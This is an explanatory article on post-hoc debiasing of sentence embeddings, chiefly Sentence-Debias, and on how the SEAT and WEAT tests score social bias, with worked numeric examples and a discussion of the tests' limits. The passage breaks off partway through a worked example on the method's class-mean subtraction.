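# Sentence-Debias and other post-hoc debiasing methods for sentence embeddings: do they remove bias under SEAT-style tests?

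## What are biased sentence embeddings, and what is post-hoc debiasing?

A sentence embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a language model computes from a sentence. Search engines compare these vectors to find documents on the same subject as a query, and classifiers take them as input. The models that compute them, called encoders, are trained on large collections of human writing and learn stereotypes about gender, race and religion from it. Post-hoc debiasing alters an existing encoder's embeddings to weaken those stereotypes without retraining the encoder. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Sentence-Debias, a widely used method of this kind. Researchers usually evaluate it with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares how close the embeddings of sentences about different social groups are to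 those of sentences about a concept such as career.

### From a sentence to a vector

Most experiments on the subject use BERT, an encoder from Google. BERT first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A stack of layers (12 in the smaller version, 24 in the larger) then revises each vector based on the other tokens, so "stick" has different vectors in "a stick" and "let's stick to it". After the last layer, each token has a vector of 768 numbers, or 1,024 in the larger version.

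Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT mostly to fill in blanks. They took 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the model until it predicted the originals well. The model also learns stereotypes from this task, because it can predict the first word of "___ is a doctor" more accurately if it has learned which pronoun usually appears there. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615 in that slot.

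BERT outputs one vector per token, and pooling reduces these to a single sentence vector. One common method averages all the token vectors. Another keeps only the vector of [CLS], a special token that BERT places in front of every input and whose final vector serves as a summary in classification tasks.

The choice of sentence vector affects how well it captures meaning. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that BERT's [CLS] vector does not meaningfully represent a sentence unless the model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a particular task. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared similarities between sentence vectors with reference ratings of closeness in meaning on seven datasets. On a scale where 100 is perfect rank correlation, the [CLS] vector from BERT without fine-tuning scored 29.19 and the average of BERT's output vectors scored 54.81. Averaging the vectors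 of GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word, scored 61.32, and the paper's own fine-tuned version of BERT scored 74.89. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SEAT, used the [CLS] vector of BERT without fine-tuning. Some bias scores in this field are therefore computed from distances between vectors that capture meaning rather poorly.

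Newer embedding models are often built from text-generating large language models. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) lists the Qwen 3 and Gemini embedding models as examples, alongside new BERT-style encoders. In text-generating models, a token's vector can't depend on later tokens, so many embedding models built from them use the last token's vector, which can reflect the whole sentence. The output is still one vector per sentence, and everything below applies to it.

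### Cosine similarity

To compare two sentence vectors, researchers nearly always use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors' matching coordinates and adds the products. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

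Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per sentence, and gave these (invented) results:

- "I am a doctor." → (2, 1)
- "He is here." → (1.4, 0.2)
- "She is here." → (0.2, −1.4)

For the doctor sentence and the "he" sentence, the products add up to 2 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 3. The lengths are about 2.24 and 1.41, so the cosine is 3 / 3.16, or 0.95. The same calculation for the "she" sentence gives −1 / 3.16, or −0.32. Doubling the doctor vector to (4, 2) would not change either cosine, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

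### What counts as bias

In this literature, bias usually means a stereotyped association between a social group and a concept that ought to be neutral to it, such as women with family or men with careers. The doctor sentence above is an example, because it lies much closer to the male sentence than to the female one and nothing in its meaning explains the gap. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) treat the unequal distances from "nurse" to "woman" and to "man" as a sign of bias. That "nurse" is near "woman" proves little by itself, since all three words refer to people and "nurse" is also fairly near "man".

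Plenty of gender information in embeddings is harmless and useful. For example, "grandmother" should be closer to "woman" than to "man". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore separated gender-specific words, which carry a gender by definition ("queen", "brother", "businesswoman"), from other words. They tried to break the link between "receptionist" and "female" while keeping the one between "queen" and "female". They also described an indirect form of bias that involves no gendered word. In the embeddings they studied, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

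Deciding which concepts should be neutral takes a judgement about society that the geometry of an embedding can't settle. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes a "neutral" word as one that should be unrelated to any social group under some subjective worldview. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) found that some of the associations in word vectors accurately reflected how men and women are distributed across occupations. An embedding that puts "nurse" nearer to "woman" may therefore accurately reflect who works as a nurse and still count as biased, on the view that a program shouldn't act on that difference.

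An association in a vector is also different from unequal treatment of a person. Gallegos and colleagues class stereotyping as a representational harm, a demeaning or distorted picture of a group, and discrimination as an allocational harm, an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities. Stereotyping may lead to discrimination. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which someone searches a university's directory for a computer science PhD student. If the embedding places "John" closer than "Mary" to computing terms, the search engine may rank John's page above Mary's even when the pages differ only in the name. Whether real systems behave this way has to be measured separately.

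### Intrinsic and extrinsic tests

Intrinsic tests, such as SEAT, measure bias in a model's vectors or word predictions. Extrinsic tests measure bias in the model's results on a task, typically as a gap in error rates between groups.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the extrinsic kind with coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer. A system that links the pronoun to the farmer when it is "he" but fails when it is "she" has a gender bias that affects its output, whether or not its vectors appear biased. The WinoBias dataset consists of sentences like this. Another dataset, BiasInBios, is used to test how accurately a model predicts people's professions from their biographies, comparing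 its accuracy for women and for men.

(Usage is not uniform. Delobelle and colleagues call bias "intrinsic" when it comes from the original training and "extrinsic" when it comes from fine-tuning, which divides the subject by the origin of the bias instead of the place of measurement.)

Intrinsic tests are easy to run because they need only a list of words or sentences, not a downstream task, which helps explain their popularity. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers at the main language-processing and fairness conferences since January 2020 that used SEAT or its word-level predecessor. Work on debiasing embeddings assumes that lowering such a score will reduce bias in applications, but they knew of no earlier research that had confirmed this.

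### From words to sentences

The field began with word embeddings, which assign each word one vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied 300-dimensional vectors that the program word2vec had learned from Google News. Simple arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The team generated 150 analogies from the pair "she" and "he" and showed each to ten US crowd workers. For 29 of the analogies, at least five workers judged the analogy to be a gender stereotype. The differences between paired words such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man" lay largely along one shared direction. As a remedy, the team removed that direction from the words they considered neutral.

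In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues published the standard measure of bias in word embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Science*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect associations that people do not report, and reproduced a range of known human biases in GloVe vectors. Encoders that read whole sentences were already being developed, and BERT followed in 2018. May and colleagues extended WEAT to sentences in 2019, and in 2020 Liang and colleagues extended the 2016 debiasing method to sentences as Sentence-Debias.

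Post-hoc debiasing is appealing largely because it avoids retraining the encoder. Liang and colleagues observe that retraining GloVe or word2vec takes a few hours on a single machine, whereas training encoders like BERT took several weeks on hundreds of machines. Repeating that whenever a new bias is found would be impractical. Sentences are also harder to debias than words. An engineer can correct the vectors for a finite vocabulary once and store them, but the number of possible sentences is unlimited, so the correction has to be a rule that works on any vector the encoder may produce.

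Surveys disagree on what to call such rules. Bansal (2022), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, uses "post-processing" for methods that leave training alone and suit cases where retraining would take too many resources. Gallegos and colleagues classify embedding projection as "pre-processing". "Post-hoc" avoids the confusion because it means only that the method is applied after training. These methods have also been used on newer models than the ones they were first applied to. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applies Sentence-Debias to the final-layer vectors of a large language model with eight billion parameters.

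### Projecting out a direction

The operation at the heart of most post-hoc methods is orthogonal projection. It assumes that a group attribute such as gender varies along one or a few directions in the embedding space, the bias subspace, and it deletes whatever part of a vector lies along them. If $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the debiased version of an embedding $h$ is

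$$\hat h = h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle h,v_j\rangle\,v_j$$

where $\langle h,v_j\rangle$ is the sum of products from the top of the cosine formula. In practice $k$ is usually 1, according to *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package of fairness methods.

The invented vectors from earlier show the steps. Subtracting the "she" sentence from the "he" sentence gives (1.4, 0.2) − (0.2, −1.4) = (1.2, 1.6). Its length is 2, so the gender direction of length 1 is $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The doctor sentence, $h$ = (2, 1), extends along this direction by 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Its gender component is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and taking that away leaves

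$$\hat h=(2,\,1)-(1.2,\,1.6)=(0.8,\,-0.6).$$

The new vector is at a right angle to $v$, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Its cosine similarity to the "he" sentence has fallen from 0.95 to 0.71, and its similarity to the "she" sentence has risen from −0.32 to 0.71, so by this measure the stereotype is gone.

The same subtraction would turn both the "he" sentence and the "she" sentence into (0.8, −0.6), erasing the difference between them, which is harmless gender information. Bolukbasi and colleagues guarded against this by treating gender-specific words separately. The example also exaggerates the damage because its vectors have only two dimensions. Removing one of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves 767, so most of what the vector encodes should survive. But traces of gender could also remain in those 767 dimensions, because the subtraction is only guaranteed to remove what lies along $v$.

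These methods raise two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether projection and other methods lower the SEAT score of a real encoder, where researchers must estimate the gender direction from a sample of sentences and may estimate it badly. The second is whether a lower score means that bias was removed. The term "debiased" is not evidence that it was, since Gallegos and colleagues, following common practice, apply it to the output of any mitigation technique, whether or not the technique worked. SEAT alone cannot show that bias was removed either. May and colleagues warned when they introduced the test that it can detect the presence of bias but not its absence.

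## What does SEAT measure, and how is its score computed?

SEAT takes four sets of sentences, containing, for example, male names, female names, career words and family words. In this example, it measures whether male names are more strongly associated with career over family than female names are. The score is calculated almost exactly as in WEAT, the word-level test, where the arithmetic is easier to follow.

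### The word-level test

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from psychology studies that gave people the Implicit Association Test. Their gender and career test has eight male names (such as John, Paul and Mike), eight female names (such as Amy, Joan and Lisa), eight career words (such as "executive", "salary" and "office") and eight family words (such as "home", "parents" and "wedding"). For each name, they measured how much closer its GloVe vector was to the career words than to the family words. This difference was greater for the male names than for the female names, with an effect size of 1.81.

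When 38,797 people completed the human version online, the effect size was 0.72. GloVe's is two and a half times as large, but the two aren't comparable measures of bias. As Caliskan and colleagues point out, the "subjects" in WEAT are words, so its effect size depends on how much words differ from one another rather than on how much people do.

The score also depends only on how much closer the male or female names are to a word such as "wedding", so an embedding doesn't score higher just because every name is close to it.

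### From words to bland sentences

An encoder such as BERT can process a single word, but people use it on sentences. May and colleagues therefore put WEAT's words into templates, which are short sentences with a gap. The name "Adam" yields eight sentences, including "This is Adam.", "Adam is here." and "The person's name is Adam." A concept word such as "caress" yields sentences such as "This is a caress." and "The caresses are here." The encoder turns each sentence into a vector, with pooling where necessary, and SEAT then computes its score from these vectors in the same way that WEAT does from word vectors.

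May and colleagues designed the templates to carry little meaning, and called them "semantically bleached." A sentence like "Adam fixed the engine" would mix the encoder's associations with Adam and with engines. "This is Adam." adds very little to the name, so any association in the vector should come from the name. The drawback is that people rarely give such sentences to a search engine or a classifier. May and colleagues also later suspected that the templates carried more meaning for the encoder than they had intended.

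### The effect size

Call the first two sets of sentences $X$ and $Y$, and the other two $A$ and $B$. In the career test, $X$ holds the male names, $Y$ the female names, $A$ the career words and $B$ the family words. The first step gives every sentence $w$ in $X$ and $Y$ an association score:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If "This is John." has an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to the career sentences and 0.50 to the family sentences, its association is the difference, 0.06. A positive association means the sentence is closer to the career sentences, and a negative one means it is closer to the family sentences.

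The second step compares the two groups. The effect size $d$ is the difference between their mean associations, divided by the standard deviation of all the associations together:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma_{X\cup Y}}$$

where $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the two means and $\sigma_{X\cup Y}$ is the standard deviation. A $d$ of zero means that the test measured no difference between the groups. In the career test, a positive $d$ is the stereotype (men with career, women with family) and a negative $d$ is its reverse.

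For example, in a test with two sentences per group, the male sentences might have associations of 0.06 and 0.04, and the female ones 0.01 and −0.01. The group means are 0.05 and 0, so the numerator is 0.05. The mean of all four associations is 0.025, and they differ from it by 0.035, 0.015, −0.015 and −0.035. Squaring these differences, averaging them and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0269. The effect size is 0.05 / 0.0269, or about 1.86.

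If all four associations were ten times smaller (0.006, 0.004, 0.001 and −0.001), the numerator would shrink to 0.005 and the standard deviation to 0.00269, so $d$ would still be 1.86. The encoder would barely distinguish between the male and female sentences, yet it would get the same score. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how large the gaps in similarity are.

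A little algebra makes this exact. When the two groups are the same size, let $g$ be the gap between their means and $v$ the average variance inside each group. Then

$$d=\frac{g}{\sqrt{v+g^2/4}}$$

In the example, every association is 0.01 away from its own group's mean, so $v$ is 0.0001 and the formula again gives 1.86. If there were no variation inside the groups, $d$ would be 2, its maximum, however small the gap. The 1.81 for GloVe is close to this maximum.

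Under the same formula, the score can fall while the gap between the group means stays the same. Suppose altering the vectors changes the male associations to 0.15 and −0.05, and the female ones to 0.10 and −0.10. The group means are still 0.05 and 0, but $d$ drops from 1.86 to 0.49 because the sentences within each group differ more. A debiasing method can therefore lower $d$ either by narrowing the gap between groups or by spreading out the associations within them, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. A method that shrinks every association by the same factor doesn't change $d$.

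### What projection does to the numerator

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of vectors, so one can first rescale every sentence vector to length 1. The numerator of $d$ then equals

$$(\bar x-\bar y)\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$$

where the bars denote the average rescaled vector of each set. The first bracket is a direction from the female sentences to the male ones, and the second a direction from family to career. The numerator is large when the two directions line up and zero when they are at right angles.

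Projection methods also begin with a gender direction, but they estimate it from their own word pairs or sentences, while the test's direction comes from its own lists. Removing the method's direction reduces the numerator to the extent that the two directions agree. This relationship is only approximate, because projection also changes the vectors' lengths and therefore the rescaling. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for a fairness toolkit, reports that the debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues left some gender bias in word2vec as measured by WEAT. A mismatch of directions is one possible explanation.

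### The p-value

A high $d$ can also arise by luck, especially from short lists. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a paper on bias tests for European languages, warns that an effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors happen to be distributed in the embedding space. WEAT and SEAT guard against this with a permutation test. It adds up the associations in each group and subtracts one total from the other, without dividing by the standard deviation. With $n$ sentences in each group, the result is

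$$S=n\,(\bar s_X-\bar s_Y)$$

The procedure pools the sentences of $X$ and $Y$, splits the pool into two new sets of equal size without regard to group, and recalculates $S$. It repeats this for many splits, or for all of them. The p-value is the share of splits whose result, $S_i$, is at least as large as that of the real grouping:

$$p=\frac{\text{number of splits with } S_i\ge S}{\text{number of all splits}}$$

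A small p-value means that a random division of the same sentences would rarely produce so large a difference.

The four associations in the example allow only six splits. The real one gives $S$ = 0.10, and none of the other five reaches that, so $p$ is 1/6, or about 0.17. An effect size of 1.86 is therefore not significant with two sentences per group. Eight names per group allow 12,870 splits, enough for a p-value below 0.0001. When there are more than 100,000 splits, May and colleagues draw 99,999 at random and count one additional split as a success, which makes 0.00001 the smallest p-value their code can return. (Caliskan and colleagues had fitted a normal curve to the random results instead. May and colleagues dropped this because their data did not always follow one.)

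The p-value is one-sided. It counts only splits at or above the real value, so it can be small only when the association runs in the direction of the stereotype. Swapping the two groups in the example changes $d$ to −1.86, an equally strong association in the opposite direction. All six splits then reach or exceed the real value, so $p$ is 1. May and colleagues found a similar result with a real encoder, ELMo, which had an effect size of −0.38 and a p-value of 1 on a race test.

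A one-sided test suited Caliskan and colleagues, who wanted to know whether embeddings reproduce known human biases. It is awkward for judging a debiasing method, which may overshoot and produce the reverse association. For example, in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021), BERT with Sentence-Debias scored 0.458 on one test of gender and mathematics and −0.626 on another. Only the first score is marked as statistically significant. The second is further from zero, but a negative score cannot be significant under this one-sided test.

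Choosing a two-sided test in software may not fix this. WEFE, a Python library for measuring bias in word embeddings, runs the one-sided test by default but also offers a "two-sided" option. That option compares the absolute value of each shuffled result with the signed original result. A reversed association gives a negative original result, which is smaller than any absolute value, so the p-value is still 1.

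For these reasons, reading the effect sizes is better than counting the significant ones. Meade and colleagues average the absolute values of $d$ over a group of tests, so −0.6 counts as much as 0.6. Unmodified BERT averages 0.620 on the six gender tests. McGill NLP's *Bias Bench*, a public leaderboard for debiasing methods, averages the gender, race and religion tests into one figure, which is 0.590 for BERT. Such averages register overshooting, but they don't show which stereotype changed or in which direction.

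### The gender, race and religion tests

Most debiasing papers report six gender tests, numbered after the WEAT tests they come from. Some of the tests represent men and women by first names, and others by what May and colleagues call group terms, such as "man", "girl", "she" and "son".

| Test | Groups represented by | Concepts compared |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT-6 | First names | Career and family |
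| SEAT-6b | Group terms | Career and family |
| SEAT-7 | Group terms | Mathematics and arts |
| SEAT-7b | First names | Mathematics and arts |
| SEAT-8 | Group terms | Science and arts |
| SEAT-8b | First names | Science and arts |

The "b" marks the version that May and colleagues added by replacing names with group terms or group terms with names. Test 6b therefore uses group terms, while 7b and 8b use names. May and colleagues found significant associations more often with names than with group terms.

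The tests overlap a good deal. Tests 7 and 8 share the words "poetry", "art", "dance", "literature", "novel", "symphony" and "drama", so an encoder's scores on them are not independent evidence. The lists also contain a few odd choices, such as "Einstein" among Test 8's science words and "Shakespeare" among its arts words, which put a famous man on each side of a test about gender.

For race, Meade and colleagues use seven tests. SEAT-3, 4 and 5 compare European American names (Adam, Harry) and African American names (Jamel, Latisha) with pleasant and unpleasant words, using lists of different lengths. SEAT-3b and 5b replace the names with group terms. ABW-1 and ABW-2 cover the "angry black woman" stereotype. The version with names compares Emily, Molly and Claire with Keisha, Ebony and Latoya, and compares words like "calm" and "quiet" with words like "loud" and "hostile".

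The four religion tests are Religion-1, 1b, 2 and 2b. The "b" has a different meaning here, as Religion-1 and 2 compare Christian with Islamic terms ("church" and "mosque", for example), while 1b and 2b compare Christian with Jewish terms. Religion-1 and 1b use eight good and eight bad words, and Religion-2 and 2b use 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant ones. All four measure whether a religion's terms lie closer to positive or negative words, and none covers a more specific religious stereotype.

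### Two versions of the denominator

Published formulas for $d$ have different denominators. May and colleagues divide by the standard deviation over $X$ and $Y$, as above. Meade and colleagues print a formula that divides by the standard deviation over $A$ and $B$, and Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022) print the same formula in different notation in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*.

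Part of the disagreement is only a difference in labels. Meade and colleagues always use $A$ and $B$ for the groups and $X$ and $Y$ for the concepts. In SEAT-6, May and colleagues use $X$ and $Y$ for the groups, represented by names, and $A$ and $B$ for the concepts. Swapping the two pairs of sets doesn't change the numerator, and both denominators then measure variation among the names, so the two formulas give the same $d$. The same is true of SEAT-6b and the race tests.

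In SEAT-7 and 8 and their "b" versions, however, May and colleagues follow the original WEAT tests, with the mathematics, science and arts words in $X$ and $Y$ and the gender words in $A$ and $B$. Their denominator in these tests is the variation among concept sentences, whereas Meade and colleagues' formula still uses the variation among group sentences, so the same encoder can get different scores.

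May and colleagues explain in an appendix that SEAT's code calculates the effect size over $X$ and $Y$, exactly as Caliskan and colleagues did. The code uses the "unbiased" standard deviation, which divides by the number of sentences minus one. This would change the worked example from 1.86 to 1.61. WEFE uses the same two sets but divides by the full number of sentences, so it would return 1.86. The difference hardly matters in practice, because eight names per group in eight templates make 128 sentences, enough that the two versions differ by less than half a percent. The choice of sets may matter more. The formula printed by Meade and colleagues doesn't show which denominator produced their published scores, so the code is the better guide for anyone trying to reproduce them.

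### What May and colleagues found in seven encoders

May and colleagues ran SEAT on seven encoders. The simplest, CBoW, averages the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) are networks trained to produce sentence vectors. ELMo, GPT and BERT (the larger version) are language models, which learn by predicting words.

The table gives the effect sizes for five tests with bland templates. The first checks the method by testing whether flowers are associated with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, which is a common and uncontroversial association. A dagger marks results that remained significant at the 0.01 level after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, when many tests are run, some will appear significant by chance.

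| Encoder | Flowers and insects | Race (SEAT-3) | Gender and career (SEAT-6) | Angry black woman | Gender and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 1.56† | 0.52† | 1.74† | 0.62† | 0.79† |
| InferSent | 1.65† | 1.07† | 1.69† | 0.98† | 0.57 |
| GenSen | 1.22† | 0.97† | 1.63† | 1.05† | 0.83† |
| USE | 1.38† | 0.32 | 0.83† | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| ELMo | 0.42† | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.52 | −0.15 |
| GPT | 0.81† | 0.19 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
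| BERT | 0.62† | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.17 | 0.39 |

CBoW, InferSent and GenSen show nearly every bias in the table, and their scores for gender and career are close to the maximum. In the three language models, only the harmless association between flowers and pleasantness remains significant after the correction, and it is weaker than in the other encoders. USE falls between these two groups.

The competence column comes from a psychology experiment on a "double bind" for women in jobs that people regard as male. People judged a woman less competent than a man in the same position when her performance was unclear, and less likeable when she had clearly succeeded. May and colleagues also tested the double bind with fuller sentences, such as "Amy is an engineer" paired with "The engineer is competent." With these sentences, BERT scored 1.17 on competence, compared with 0.39 with bland templates,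 but the result was not significant after the correction. They found much weaker evidence for the double bind than for the older stereotypes.

Running the tests on single words, without templates, tended to produce larger effect sizes, but fewer of them were significant. CBoW's score on the race test was 1.41 with words and 0.52 with sentences. The number of items probably explains part of the difference in significance. Putting eight names into eight templates produces 64 sentences, which the permutation test shuffles as though they were separate observations. A modest effect can therefore reach significance more easily with sentences, which is another reason to be cautious about significance stars.

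### Why a low score does not show that bias is absent

SEAT cannot show the absence of bias, so May and colleagues cautioned against concluding that the newest encoders in the comparison were the least biased, even though they appeared to be. They pointed out that the developers had trained these models on ordinary human writing without any mechanism to control bias, so it would be surprising if the models had learned none.

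SEAT's most obvious limitation is that it can detect only the associations it tests. SEAT-6, for example, tests eight names per gender against eight career words and eight family words. An encoder might score zero on it and still link women with nursing or men with violence, because the test contains no sentences about nursing or violence. Adding tests would cover more associations but not all of them, since there is no complete list of stereotypes or of the ways to express them.

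SEAT may also miss an association that it tests for. On single words, the effect size for flowers and insects was only 0.22 for BERT and −0.03 for ELMo, neither significant. Either these models had not learned that people like flowers better than insects, which seems unlikely after training on billions of words, or the cosine similarities between their vectors did not reveal it. May and colleagues suggested that cosine similarity may be an inadequate measure for such encoders. If so, a low score on gender could have the same cause. The [CLS] vector they used for BERT is a particular concern because it captures meaning poorly without fine-tuning.

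Some encoders also gave inconsistent results on closely related tests, so May and colleagues concluded that a bias found by SEAT may not extend beyond the specific words and sentences in the test. A high score is evidence that the tested names and concept words are associated in the test's templates, but not yet that the association holds for men and women in general.

Meade and colleagues repeat the warning for all the intrinsic tests in their survey. Their results also show that BERT's earlier low scores did not establish that it was unbiased. On SEAT-6, May and colleagues had measured 0.08 for the larger BERT, but Meade and colleagues measured 0.931 for the smaller one, a statistically significant result. A debiasing method that lowered 0.931 to 0.08 would only bring the smaller model to a score that May and colleagues had already declined to accept as evidence of an unbiased encoder.

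## How does Sentence-Debias work, and what did its authors find?

Sentence-Debias extends Hard-Debias, which Bolukbasi and colleagues developed for word vectors. Hard-Debias treats neutral words and gendered words differently. Liang and colleagues kept only the treatment for neutral words and applied it to every sentence.

### Hard-Debias, the method for words

Hard-Debias begins with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". A single pair would be unreliable. For example, "man" can refer to people in general and is also a verb, as in "man the station", so its difference from "woman" reflects more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked each pair against 100 words that crowd workers considered female or male by definition, such as "waitress". Sorting these words by whether they were closer to "she" or to "he" gave the right gender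 for 92%, compared with only 75% for "Mary" and "John".

To combine the pairs, the method subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its word vectors. This removes what the two words have in common ("she" and "he" are both pronouns, for example) and leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which all these vectors spread out the most. It can also find further directions, each with the greatest spread at right angles to those before it. The first $k$ directions form the bias subspace. For the ten gender pairs, the first direction accounted for far more of the spread than any other, so the team used only that one as the gender direction, $g$.

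This assumes that gender lies along a straight line in the embedding space. *Exploring the Linear Subspace* (2020) tested the assumption on word vectors with a version of the method that allows curved subspaces, and concluded that a linear one captures gender bias well.

Hard-Debias then edits the vectors in two ways. It neutralises words that should not carry gender, such as "nurse", by subtracting their component along $g$ and rescaling the result to length 1. It equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should differ in gender and in nothing else. Both words get the same coordinates outside the gender direction, and opposite components of equal size along it. If $\nu$ is the pair's midpoint without its component along $g$, the two new vectors are

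$$\nu\pm\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

where the square root gives them length 1.

An invented example in two dimensions shows why the second edit, equalising, matters. The first coordinate is gender, with positive values for female, and the starting vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "female" and (0.28, 0.96) for "male". Both words fall on the female side, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for this pair in word2vec. After neutralising, "nurse" is (0, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.6 to "female" and 0.96 to "male", so it is still closer to "male". Equalising moves the pair to (0.63, 0.78) and (−0.63, 0.78), which gives "nurse" a similarity of 0.78 to both. In general, every neutralised word is equally close to both members of every equalised pair.

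Equalising also erases legitimate differences within a pair. English speakers talk of grandfathering a regulation but not grandmothering one, and equalised vectors lose this distinction.

### Why Sentence-Debias does not equalise

Equalising needs a list of the pairs to equalise. People can list word pairs, but Liang and colleagues point out that nobody could find all the sentences containing "man" and "woman", so they skipped the step. They argue that this does no harm, because a sentence vector without its component in the bias subspace is at a right angle to that subspace whatever its length, and so contains no bias under their definition.

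That is true only because the definition equates bias with the component that the method subtracts, so such a result proves little. For example, the documentation of the toolkit Responsibly reports that Hard-Debias reduces the average size of neutral words' components along the gender direction in word2vec from 0.073 to about 0.000000002. Projecting out any direction would reduce the components along it to practically zero, even if that direction captured gender badly.

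Without equalising, the projection doesn't automatically lower a SEAT score. Male and female sentences can still differ along the directions it leaves unchanged, so a career sentence may remain closer to one group than to the other.

### The four steps

The first step is to choose words that indicate the groups. For gender, Liang and colleagues use the same ten pairs as Hard-Debias. For religion, they use six sets of three words, such as "synagogue", "church" and "mosque", or "rabbi", "priest" and "imam". Bolukbasi and colleagues had already defined Hard-Debias for sets of words as well as pairs, with racial and religious bias in mind. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) applied this to race and religion in word vectors.

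Some of the chosen words also appear in SEAT. *FairLangProc* lists eight male and eight female words for the word-level version of Test 7, and six of each are among the method's ten pairs. That test therefore partly evaluates the method on words used to find the gender direction.

The second step puts the words into sentences. May and colleagues had used bland templates for measurement, but Liang and colleagues expected ordinary sentences to give a better estimate of how gender appears in different contexts. They searched five collections of English text:

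- formal Wikipedia articles, of which they used the first 10% of a standard dataset
- written film reviews
- Reddit discussions of politics, electronics and relationships
- dialogue from the television series *Friends*
- spoken reviews from online videos

The average sentence length ranges from 8 words in the *Friends* dialogue to 24 in the Wikipedia text. Whenever a sentence contains one of the chosen words, the method makes a copy with the corresponding word for the other group. For example, "his fans" in a film review becomes "her fans" in the copy. For religion, each sentence yields three versions. In the team's own experiments, larger and more varied collections of sentences tended to give lower SEAT scores after debiasing.

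Swapping words can also introduce errors. The list pairs "his" with "her" but has no entry for "him", so a mechanical swap would turn "I saw her" into "I saw his". The difference between the two sentences' vectors would then reflect grammar as well as gender.

The third step is to encode the sentences and apply PCA to the resulting vectors to find the bias subspace. For BERT, the sentence vector is the "pooled output", which is the [CLS] vector after one additional layer. For ELMo, it is the average of the sentence's word vectors. The researchers assume that all sentences share one bias subspace, so that the gender direction is the same in a sentence about a boy coding as in one about girls at a playground. The evidence for a linear gender subspace in word vectors doesn't establish this, since an encoder might represent gender differently in different contexts.

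The last step takes each new sentence vector and subtracts its projection onto the bias subspace. When BERT has been fine-tuned for a task, this is done just before the classification layer. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's vectors, so the subspace has to be estimated again for every task.

### Which mean does the method subtract before PCA?

Nothing in PCA refers to gender. It returns a gender direction only if gender is what varies most among the vectors it receives, so other differences between sentences have to be removed beforehand. Hard-Debias does this by subtracting the midpoint of each pair. Equation 3 in Liang and colleagues instead subtracts the mean of each class, meaning the average of all male sentences from every male sentence, and the average of all female sentences from every female one:

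$$\mathbf V=\mathrm{PCA}_k\Big(\bigcup_{j=1}^{d}\ \bigcup_{w\in\mathcal R_j}(w-\mu_j)\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal R_j$ is the set of sentence vectors for class $j$, and $\mu_j$ is their mean. Taken literally, the change removes the difference that the method is supposed to find.

Suppose an encoder gives two numbers per sentence, the first for gender and the second for topic. There are two sentences, one about sport and one about cooking, each in a male and a female version:

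| | Male version | Female version |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | (1, 5) | (−1, 5) |
| Cooking | (1, −5) | (−1, −5) |

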